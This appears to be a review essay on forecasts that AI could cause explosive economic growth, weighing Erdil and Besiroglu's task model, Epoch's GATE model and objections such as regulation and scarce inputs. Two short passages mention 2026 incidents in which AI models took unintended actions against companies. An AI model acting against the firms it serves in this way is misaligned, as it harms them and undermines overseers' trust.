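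The assumption of almost unlimited input is a strong one. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if AI added only nine times the present input to each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They also estimate that all the world's computing hardware at the time could run at most 100 million digital workers. In the example with f = 10% and ρ = −1, output rises 53-fold if automated tasks get 100 times their present input, and 92-fold if they get 1,000 times. With a world workforce of about 3.5 billion, even the hundredfold increase in input requires around 300 billion digital workers, about 3,000 times as many as that hardware could run.

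Jones and Tonetti (2026) point out in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that firms tend to switch to a machine when it costs about as much as the worker, so the switch itself adds almost nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. They used ChatGPT's research tool to work out when each task was automated, a measurement they call "heroic", so the exact figure deserves little trust. Still, their account explains how automation could drive most productivity growth for seventy years without any sudden jump.

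AI could break this pattern if it were already far cheaper than a person when it learned a task. In the review's model, a year of AI work costs $15,000, while an American worker earns about $78,000. The AI is much cheaper, but far from free. If hardware prices keep halving every two and a half years, its cost would fall below $1,000 after ten years, so the gains would build up gradually.

Erdil and Besiroglu also need a value for ρ, which they take from studies of how easily American firms substitute capital for labour. These studies give elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti argue that these figures are too high for substitution between tasks, because firms can hand more tasks to machines when wages rise, and the measured elasticity includes that response. They therefore treat the measured elasticity as an upper limit and choose 0.3 for tasks, which means a ρ of about −2.3. Erdil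 and Besiroglu had suggested that values of ρ below −2 could block very large gains but were probably outside the plausible range.

Jones and Tonetti's argument about the upper limit seems right, although it is also consistent with values other than 0.3. They also cite the history of computers. A chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as one would expect with an elasticity below one.

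| Elasticity between tasks | Rise in output, f = 5% | f = 10% | f = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 22,000-fold | 2,200-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.5 | 400-fold | 100-fold | 16-fold |
| 0.33 | 89-fold | 32-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.3 (Jones and Tonetti) | 72-fold | 27-fold | 7-fold |
| 0 (Clancy's example) | 20-fold | 10-fold | 4-fold |

With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, the main example gives a 27-fold rise instead of 100-fold, which is still enough for 12 years of 30% annual growth. The fraction f matters about as much as the elasticity, and Erdil and Besiroglu admit they have no good information about it. They consider this argument weaker than their other two and advise caution about relying on it if those fail.

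### If automation takes decades

AI might automate easy tasks soon and hard ones, such as general physical work, much later. Even a 10,000-fold rise in output, spread evenly over 80 years, would mean growth of just 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu find this objection more compelling than most but still judge it "unlikely" to block explosive growth. They expect the move from AI with noticeable economic effects to full automation to take at most 30 to 40 years. Studies estimate that full automation would require no more than about ten orders of magnitude more computing power than AI with noticeable economic effects, and better hardware, better software and higher spending would all help close that gap.

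The Epoch researchers add that most of the gain from automation comes late. Suppose machines take over 1% of today's tasks every year, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5 and almost unlimited AI input. When people still do half the tasks, automating one more percent raises output by about 4%. When they do a tenth, it raises output by 23%, and when they do 8%, by more than 30%. The gains grow because each additional percent is a larger share of the tasks people still do. The researchers conclude that if full automation is possible, it is difficult to construct a scenario without explosive growth.

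Such a scenario is easy to construct if AI input is large but limited. Suppose each automated task gets 100 times its present input and freed workers move to the remaining tasks. Growth from automation then peaks at about 10% a year if full automation takes a century, about 28% if it takes 40 years, and nearly 40% if it takes 30 years. The authors' slowest estimates therefore give results close to the threshold, and the upper part of the 10% to 33% range that they call "unlikely" looks more reasonable than the lower part.

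### Work that needs human supervision or a human touch

People might also have to keep some tasks because AI cannot be trusted with them. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. If it stays unsolved, companies may need people to check AI's work or make the important decisions, which would increase f in the formula. Erdil and Besiroglu think f = 25% with an elasticity of a third could plausibly block explosive growth, though they judge it "unlikely" overall that alignment problems will do so.

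Supervision could be more restrictive than this. The formula reserves some tasks for people and lets AI do the rest alone, but people may need to check the work in every task. If each check takes a tenth of the time the task used to take, output can rise at most tenfold, however much AI there is, because checking one kind of work does not replace checking another. AI systems that check each other reliably would loosen this limit. Trust may already be a problem, though. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, suggests that recent incidents, in which models from Anthropic and OpenAI took unintended actions against companies, could be enough to slow adoption.

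Some work may stay with people because customers want a person to do it. Computers play better chess than any human, but people still pay to watch human tournaments, and they may also prefer human teachers and therapists. Erdil and Besiroglu model this by replacing tasks with consumer goods. They show that measured output follows the same formula if prices reflect how much consumers value a little more of each good. They guess that people would want humans to do 5% to 10% of current tasks. With that guess and an elasticity of 0.7, output rises by three to four orders of magnitude, so they consider it "very unlikely" that such preferences would prevent explosive growth.

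The 5% to 10% figure is a judgement not based on data, but even their hard case allows an 8-fold rise. They also claim that world output has grown by three to four orders of magnitude since the Industrial Revolution, and that a taste for human work would have been a poor reason to predict that it wouldn't. Maddison's estimates put the rise since 1820 at about a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude, so this precedent is much smaller than the gain they expect. Another of their replies is that chip production, energy use or military strength could explode even if GWP did not. That may well matter more than GWP, but it is not the claim they set out to assess.

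### Epoch's GATE model

The task formula gives the total gain but not its timing. In 2025 Epoch AI released GATE, a model in which investment in chips and software determines how many tasks AI can do, and the resulting output funds further investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that Baumol effects slowed growth less than they had expected. With GATE's default ρ of −0.65, an elasticity of about 0.6, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it exceeds 30% when AI has automated 50% to 70%.

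They then made the model more pessimistic by assuming that AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors see an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three changes, growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

The task formula makes 20% annual growth look less surprising when humans still do 70% of tasks. With GATE's value of ρ, automating 30% of tasks allows output to rise about 2.5-fold, enough for five years of 20% growth. Growth can continue at that rate for longer only if automation keeps advancing quickly or other capital also grows.

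Some of GATE's results are hard to believe. In its default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call "extremely unlikely". The model also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output and fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. This is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would turn much of that into income from AI. If investors are uncertain and developers capture less of the value, the figure falls only to about 15% of world output.

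Potlogea and Ho take the gap partly as a sign that the world invests too little in AI. It seems at least as likely that the model lacks something investors can see, a possibility they also raise. GATE leaves out the slow spread of new technology, the robots needed for manual work and the market power of AI firms. It also leaves out general productivity growth and the possibility that AI software rapidly improves itself without more chips, either of which would raise growth. Potlogea and Ho worry that adding more bottlenecks would force the model towards a desired answer, but leaving out slow adoption does the same in the other direction.

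### Forecasts for the next few decades

Adoption makes an enormous difference in a model that the AI company Anthropic published through its research institute. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use an elasticity of 0.5, not far from GATE's. In their middle scenario, AI can help with 30% of the economy's tasks by 2030, the same share that produces 20% growth in GATE. But firms use it in only 40% of the cases where they could, and each use lowers costs by about 36%, or 0.45 on the logarithmic scale of the model. Labour receives 60% of income, so the total gain in productivity is roughly

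0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

That is about 3% over the whole period. Once capital has grown as well, output is 8% higher than it would have been without AI. The large gap between this result and GATE's comes mostly from how widely firms use AI and how much they save by using it, and has little to do with how well tasks substitute for each other.

In the most extreme of the three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and American output grows by 15% a year. The modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the scenarios. Faster research adds very little to growth even in the extreme case, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take decades to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation,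 so they think their estimate of research's effect is probably a minimum.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Moll and Imas call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They expect AI's abilities to keep advancing very fast, and they agree that standard growth theory allows explosive growth. But they think it would require automation to spread quickly through the whole economy, people to keep spending heavily on what AI makes cheap, and enough demand and investment to absorb the output. They think it would also require AI to automate research and cyber incidents not to destroy much value. They consider growth of 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, and have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

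Moll and Imas recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates. Growth of only 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in 15 years, while growth of 16.6% would make them 100 times as rich in 30 years. Moll and Imas call such numbers "extremely wild", yet a 100-fold gain is exactly what the review's formula gives when people keep a tenth of all tasks. Thinking about levels first is a good check on careless forecasts, but it cannot show that the formula is wrong.

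Their list of conditions is also too strict for the review's purposes. Neither the digital-worker model nor the task formula requires AI to automate research, and the formula already accounts for people spending less on what becomes cheap. The condition about speed is much harder to dismiss. Nolan cites data from the payments company Ramp in which the share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1%. Moll and Imas also limit their claim to about 2040 and decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. The review covers the whole century, so both could be right.

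Jones and Tonetti model an economy where automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. This happens even with their low elasticity of 0.3, but only when machines take over the last human tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30% by then, mainly because the author thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones and Tonetti are willing to consider.

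## Regulation, scarce inputs and the final odds

Governments could slow automation even if the technology were ready and businesses wanted it. Erdil and Besiroglu describe three ways. A government could restrict large training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI system. It could keep AI out of certain work, for instance by requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. Or it could interpret copyright law so strictly that developers lose much of their training data.

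Today's AI improves mainly with more data and computing power, and the largest training runs need enormous data centres and chips from a very narrow supply chain. Besiroglu points out in his interview with Hear This Idea that one company makes the lithography machines that print the chips, and basically one company does the printing. Regulators could therefore find these training runs, whereas they could not have found the small team with clever ideas and ordinary computers that some people once expected to build human-level AI. Besiroglu thinks that if regulation does prevent explosive growth, it will most likely be through an early ban on large training runs, before AI has shown how much wealth it can create.

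The authors still judge it "unlikely" (10% to 33%) that regulation will block explosive growth, partly because training keeps getting cheaper. In his 2023 debate with Clancy, Besiroglu estimated that the cost of training falls by about 60% a year. At that pace, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years, which a hobbyist could afford. The human brain also learns with very little energy and data, so the authors see no reason costs couldn't eventually fall that far. Enforcing a ban would then require surveillance on a scale that no government has attempted.

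This argument is good for training AI but weaker for using it. A hobbyist with a capable model could not raise world output by 30%, because that would take billions of digital workers, and governments would notice the data centres and power stations needed to run them. Hardware prices halve only about every two and a half years, so a thousandfold fall takes about 25 years. A government that had lost control of training could still limit how much of its economy ran on AI.

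But nearly every government would have to do so. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output lets AI spread and grows by 40% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After about seven years, that country produces nearly three-quarters of world output, and GWP growth passes 30%. A country that starts with 1% of world output reaches the same point in about 18 years, if it can get enough chips, energy and materials. The authors are therefore right that a lasting block needs global coordination, and rivalry between states makes that hard.

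### Nuclear weapons, nuclear power and the British export ban

Erdil and Besiroglu expect the regulation of AI to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. States coordinate on nuclear weapons, but imperfectly, and the weapons have spread. AI could give states a similar military advantage, and far more wealth than nuclear power. Besiroglu adds in the interview that energy accounts for only about 5% of world income, a small fraction of labour's share, and that people don't buy much more energy when it becomes cheaper. The world therefore gave up relatively little by restricting nuclear power.

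The comparison with weapons is less convincing for the civilian economy. A state can benefit from nuclear weapons by keeping a few in silos, whereas explosive growth requires AI in factories, hospitals and building sites. A government could race to develop AI for its armed forces and still restrict it everywhere else.

Many such restrictions already exist. In the debate, Clancy mentioned planning permission, clinical trials for new drugs, and licences for doctors, lawyers, plumbers and cosmetologists. He expected governments to adapt these rules to AI, but slowly. Besiroglu replied that the gains would create strong pressure to remove them. He also warned that AI could weaken democracy, since its owners would no longer need workers and could automate the suppression of protests. Clancy objected that Besiroglu's replies assume AI has already become very powerful. His objection is fair, because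 the first large gains would have to come while the old rules still applied.

The authors' main historical example is Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology from spreading abroad. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled artisans. Six government departments took part. Smugglers got machines and blueprints out anyway, many artisans left, and the export ban didn't cover the tools needed to build the machines. By the 1840s the policy looked futile, and Britain repealed it.

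Britain, however, was trying to stop machines from spreading abroad, not to limit their use at home. Besiroglu accepts in the interview that the motive was the opposite of restraint. The ban's failure is good evidence that a country determined to use AI would eventually obtain it, but it has no bearing on whether voters would accept a technology that threatens their jobs. The parallel is imperfect even for the spread of technology, because an artisan could carry his knowledge in his head, while nobody can smuggle out a chip factory. A trained AI model, though, is a file that a thief can copy.

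The authors admit that the record is sparse, because few technologies could ever have raised output tenfold. They find no compelling evidence that governments could have held such technologies back for long, but there is also little evidence that governments couldn't have. Regulation would also only have to last until 2100 to make a claim about this century false. If AI able to do most work arrived in 2045, a delay of 55 years would be enough, about as long as Britain kept its ban.

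So far, AI has spread quickly. In *AI in 2040*, a conversation between Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, one of them says that the expected roadblocks "don't seem to exist in practice so far". But most of today's AI still assists workers, and resistance may grow if it starts to replace them. Erdil and Besiroglu also think that large, visible failures could scare governments into action. The 2026 incidents with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are an early example. A rating in the middle of the 10% to 33% range seems about right.

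### Land, energy and the speed of construction

If AI ends the shortage of labour, the economy could run short of something else. Erdil and Besiroglu discount their 40% estimate for such a bottleneck partly because so much land and energy remain unused. Towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so built-up land could expand about 67-fold, which they round to 100-fold. They estimate that sunlight delivers about 1,000 times as much power as people use, but elsewhere in the paper they put human use at 0.01% of incoming sunlight, which would leave room for a 10,000-fold increase.

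If land and energy use had to rise in step with output, growth of 30% a year would use up a 67-fold expansion in 16 years and a 1,000-fold expansion in 26. Much of the habitable land is farm or forest, so the practical limit is lower, but even a tenfold expansion would last almost nine years. Limits of this size could therefore end explosive growth early but not prevent it.

The speed of construction is a more serious constraint. Besiroglu says in the interview that the energy needed for each dollar of output has fallen by about 30% in 20 years. At that rate, an economy growing by 30% a year would need about 28% more energy every year, so its power supply would have to keep doubling in under three years. He points out that production of data-centre chips has at least doubled every year for several years, and that Chinese production of electric cars has grown about as fast. But a single industry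 can draw workers, steel and electricity from a much larger economy, which the world as a whole cannot do. China's entire economy is a better guide, and it grew by about 10% a year for long periods and by about 15% at its fastest. The authors think that doubling that peak rate is feasible if AI helps with the building, which is plausible but untested.

The researchers allow for investment delays by cutting growth to about 60% of the simple model's prediction, but delays reduce growth by a larger share the faster an economy grows. With the same lag of about three years, the simple model has to predict 60% growth before actual growth reaches the 30% target. In the digital-worker model, this requires either doubling the saving rate or cutting the cost of each digital worker from $15,000 to about $5,600. Hardware prices would fall that far in under four years on the trend the researchers cite,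 so these delays are more likely to postpone explosive growth than to prevent it.

Clancy suggested in the debate that crucial raw materials, perhaps rare earth metals, might run short. Besiroglu answered that a resource could limit growth only if the economy depended on it, it could not be replaced even with advanced technology, and its supply could not rise about tenfold. He knew of no material that clearly met all three conditions. This is a sensible test for any proposed material, but it cannot rule out a bottleneck that nobody has thought of.

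### Physical limits and official statistics

The laws of physics must eventually stop growth, but Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "very unlikely" that this would happen early enough to matter. They estimate that computers on Earth could perform 10^40 calculations a year without violating any physical law. At about 10^23 calculations a year for each brain, that is enough for 10^17 digital workers, roughly ten million times the world's population. If each digital worker needed as much energy as a person uses now, there would still be room for a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase. These estimates are rough, but they could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing the conclusion.

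Growth might also be real but missing from official statistics. The authors define explosive growth by measured output, so unmeasured growth would count against their claim. Statistical agencies can take years to include new products, as they did with electric cars, and may survey prices too rarely to catch a short burst of growth. The authors reply that early estimates of output in large rich countries don't differ systematically from later, more thorough ones. They also cite a study finding that counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014.

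The comparison of early and late estimates is weak evidence, because both can omit the same improvements in quality. The figure for free content is more useful, but it comes from an economy in which most products changed slowly. If AI brought growth of 31%, a small error would put measured growth below the threshold for explosive growth, but growth of 60% would be very hard to miss. The authors judge it "unlikely" that poor measurement will hide explosive growth and "exceptionally unlikely" (under 1%) that this would matter in a way they care about.

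### From nine ratings to even odds

The authors rate all nine objections by the probability that each would block explosive growth.

| Objection | Rating | Probability of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Scarce inputs such as land and energy | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Slow automation | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Alignment problems | Unlikely | 10–33% |
| Growth missing from statistics | Unlikely | 10–33% |
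| Research harder than expected | Very unlikely | 1–10% |
| Preference for human work | Very unlikely | 1–10% |
| No acceleration from earlier technologies | Very unlikely | 1–10% |
| Physical limits | Very unlikely | 1–10% |

Nine small risks can add up to a large one. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them succeeds would be the product of the chances that each one fails:

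lowest: 0.67^5 × 0.90^4 = 9%

highest: 0.90^5 × 0.99^4 = 57%

The midpoints of the ranges give 24%, well below even odds.

Erdil and Besiroglu reject this calculation because they think the objections tend to succeed or fail together. If AI workers are less valuable than the models predict, companies will invest less and automation will take longer. Governments will also lose less by regulating AI, and developers will feel less urgency about alignment. If AI is extremely good at solving problems, it can help people get around many bottlenecks at once. Several objections also depend on a low elasticity of substitution between tasks. This overlap makes the chance that at least one objection succeeds smaller than if they were independent. In the extreme case, where the weaker objections succeed only when the strongest one does, the chance that none succeeds is between 67% and 90%.

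The final judgement, "about as likely as not" (33% to 66%), therefore assumes a good deal of overlap. The adjustment seems to go in the right direction, but the authors never estimate its size. Some of the links also run the other way. More powerful AI would be more profitable but also more frightening, and fear could lead to stricter regulation.

A more basic problem is that the researchers rate each objection only on whether it would block explosive growth by itself. Suppose growth would be 60% a year without obstacles, and three obstacles each reduce it by a quarter. Any one of them leaves growth at 45%, but all three together leave it at about 25%, below the threshold. None of the nine ratings covers this case, which Clancy considers the most likely.

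The authors also call any probability of explosive growth below 20% "unreasonably low" if AI can do most or all tasks. Their own ratings don't quite support this. With scarce inputs and slow automation each given a 30% chance of blocking explosive growth, and the other objections at their midpoints, the probability is 19% if the objections are independent and 70% if they overlap completely. Even odds are a reasonable guess, but someone who expects many small obstacles to accumulate could reasonably go below 20%.

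The paper gives similar odds for two different claims. In the introduction, it gives about even odds that widespread automation will happen this century and lead to explosive growth. In the discussion, it rates explosive growth about as likely as not if AI able to replace workers arrives. If both probabilities were exactly 50%, such AI would have to be certain to arrive, but "about as likely as not" covers a range wide enough for both claims. In the debate, Besiroglu gave such AI about an 80% chance of arriving this century and explosive growth a 65% chance of following, for a combined chance of about 52%.

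### Other forecasts and the authors' later views

Besiroglu's 65% and Clancy's 10% to 20% both assume that such AI arrives. In their debate, these were the odds of growth at ten times the usual rate for at least a decade, which Clancy took to mean about 20% a year per person. Over a decade, that would raise incomes about sixfold, while the event in the review requires only one year of 30% growth in total output. Besiroglu ended the debate by recommending a range of 25% to 75%, which excludes Clancy's estimate.

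Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy doesn't quite match the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu attribute to him. He gives a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time and, if it does, more than one third that it causes explosive growth, which together give more than 10% for explosive growth this century. Erdil and Besiroglu may have confused the first probability with the second. Davidson's figures are minimums, so he may be closer to even odds than their review suggests.

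Davidson also discusses a 2018 survey of experts on long-run growth. None of them gave more than a 10% chance that growth per person would average above 6% a year through 2100. But the survey did not mention AI or ask about unlikely outcomes, and an average over the whole century could hide a short period of explosive growth near the end.

Besiroglu later became more confident. In the Hear This Idea interview, he puts the chance of explosive growth at about three quarters if AI can replace most workers, and at close to 80% overall. The overall figure can be higher only if explosive growth is more likely without such AI, so he was probably rounding. In its summary of the review, Epoch AI describes the odds both as about even and as "perhaps slightly better than even".

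In a podcast conversation from around early 2025, Erdil and Barnett, then colleagues at Epoch AI, compared their forecasts. Barnett was 70% to 80% sure that cheap AI as capable as humans at everything would bring growth above 30%. Erdil's median forecast was about 35 years until growth stayed above 5% for a few years in a row, while Barnett's was 10 to 15 years. Erdil recalled that before he knew much about AI, he relied only on the outside view and might have put 30% growth about 200 years away. He had since shortened his forecasts, partly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected.

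By April 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu had left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They have a commercial interest in the outcome, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed them that month, is an investor in the company. Erdil told him that regulation was the strongest objection. He noted that the world has avoided human cloning, though he thought cloning was less valuable than AI and faced stronger taboos. He said a 10% to 20% chance that global regulation would slow AI enough to prevent explosive growth was not unreasonable. He expected countries to respond differently, with the more permissive ones growing faster.

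Besiroglu also gave Patel a shorter version of the digital-worker argument. A $30,000 chip running software as efficient as the brain could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and quickly pay for itself, so the economy might double in about a year. Doubling that fast requires owners to reinvest nearly everything the chips earn and wages to stay high as digital workers multiply. The review's model makes neither assumption and produces much slower growth.

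Erdil did not expect the necessary AI, able to do every remote job, until around 2045, and Besiroglu expected it about five years earlier. They also thought that inventions depend on factories, supply chains and experience gained in production. Edison, for example, needed power stations and cables before anyone could use his light bulb at home. They therefore rejected the idea that superhuman researchers would transform the world mainly by thinking.

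Some of Epoch AI's staff have since taken up the same issue. In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) discuss the common claim that the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years of automating AI research, with nanotechnology and swarms of solar collectors around the sun. They want forecasters to think harder about what building such things would take. In their conversation for Epoch AI, Sevilla and Edelman talk about growth of 10% a year, only a third of the rate in the review's definition of explosive growth, and joke that economists will call them insane for it.
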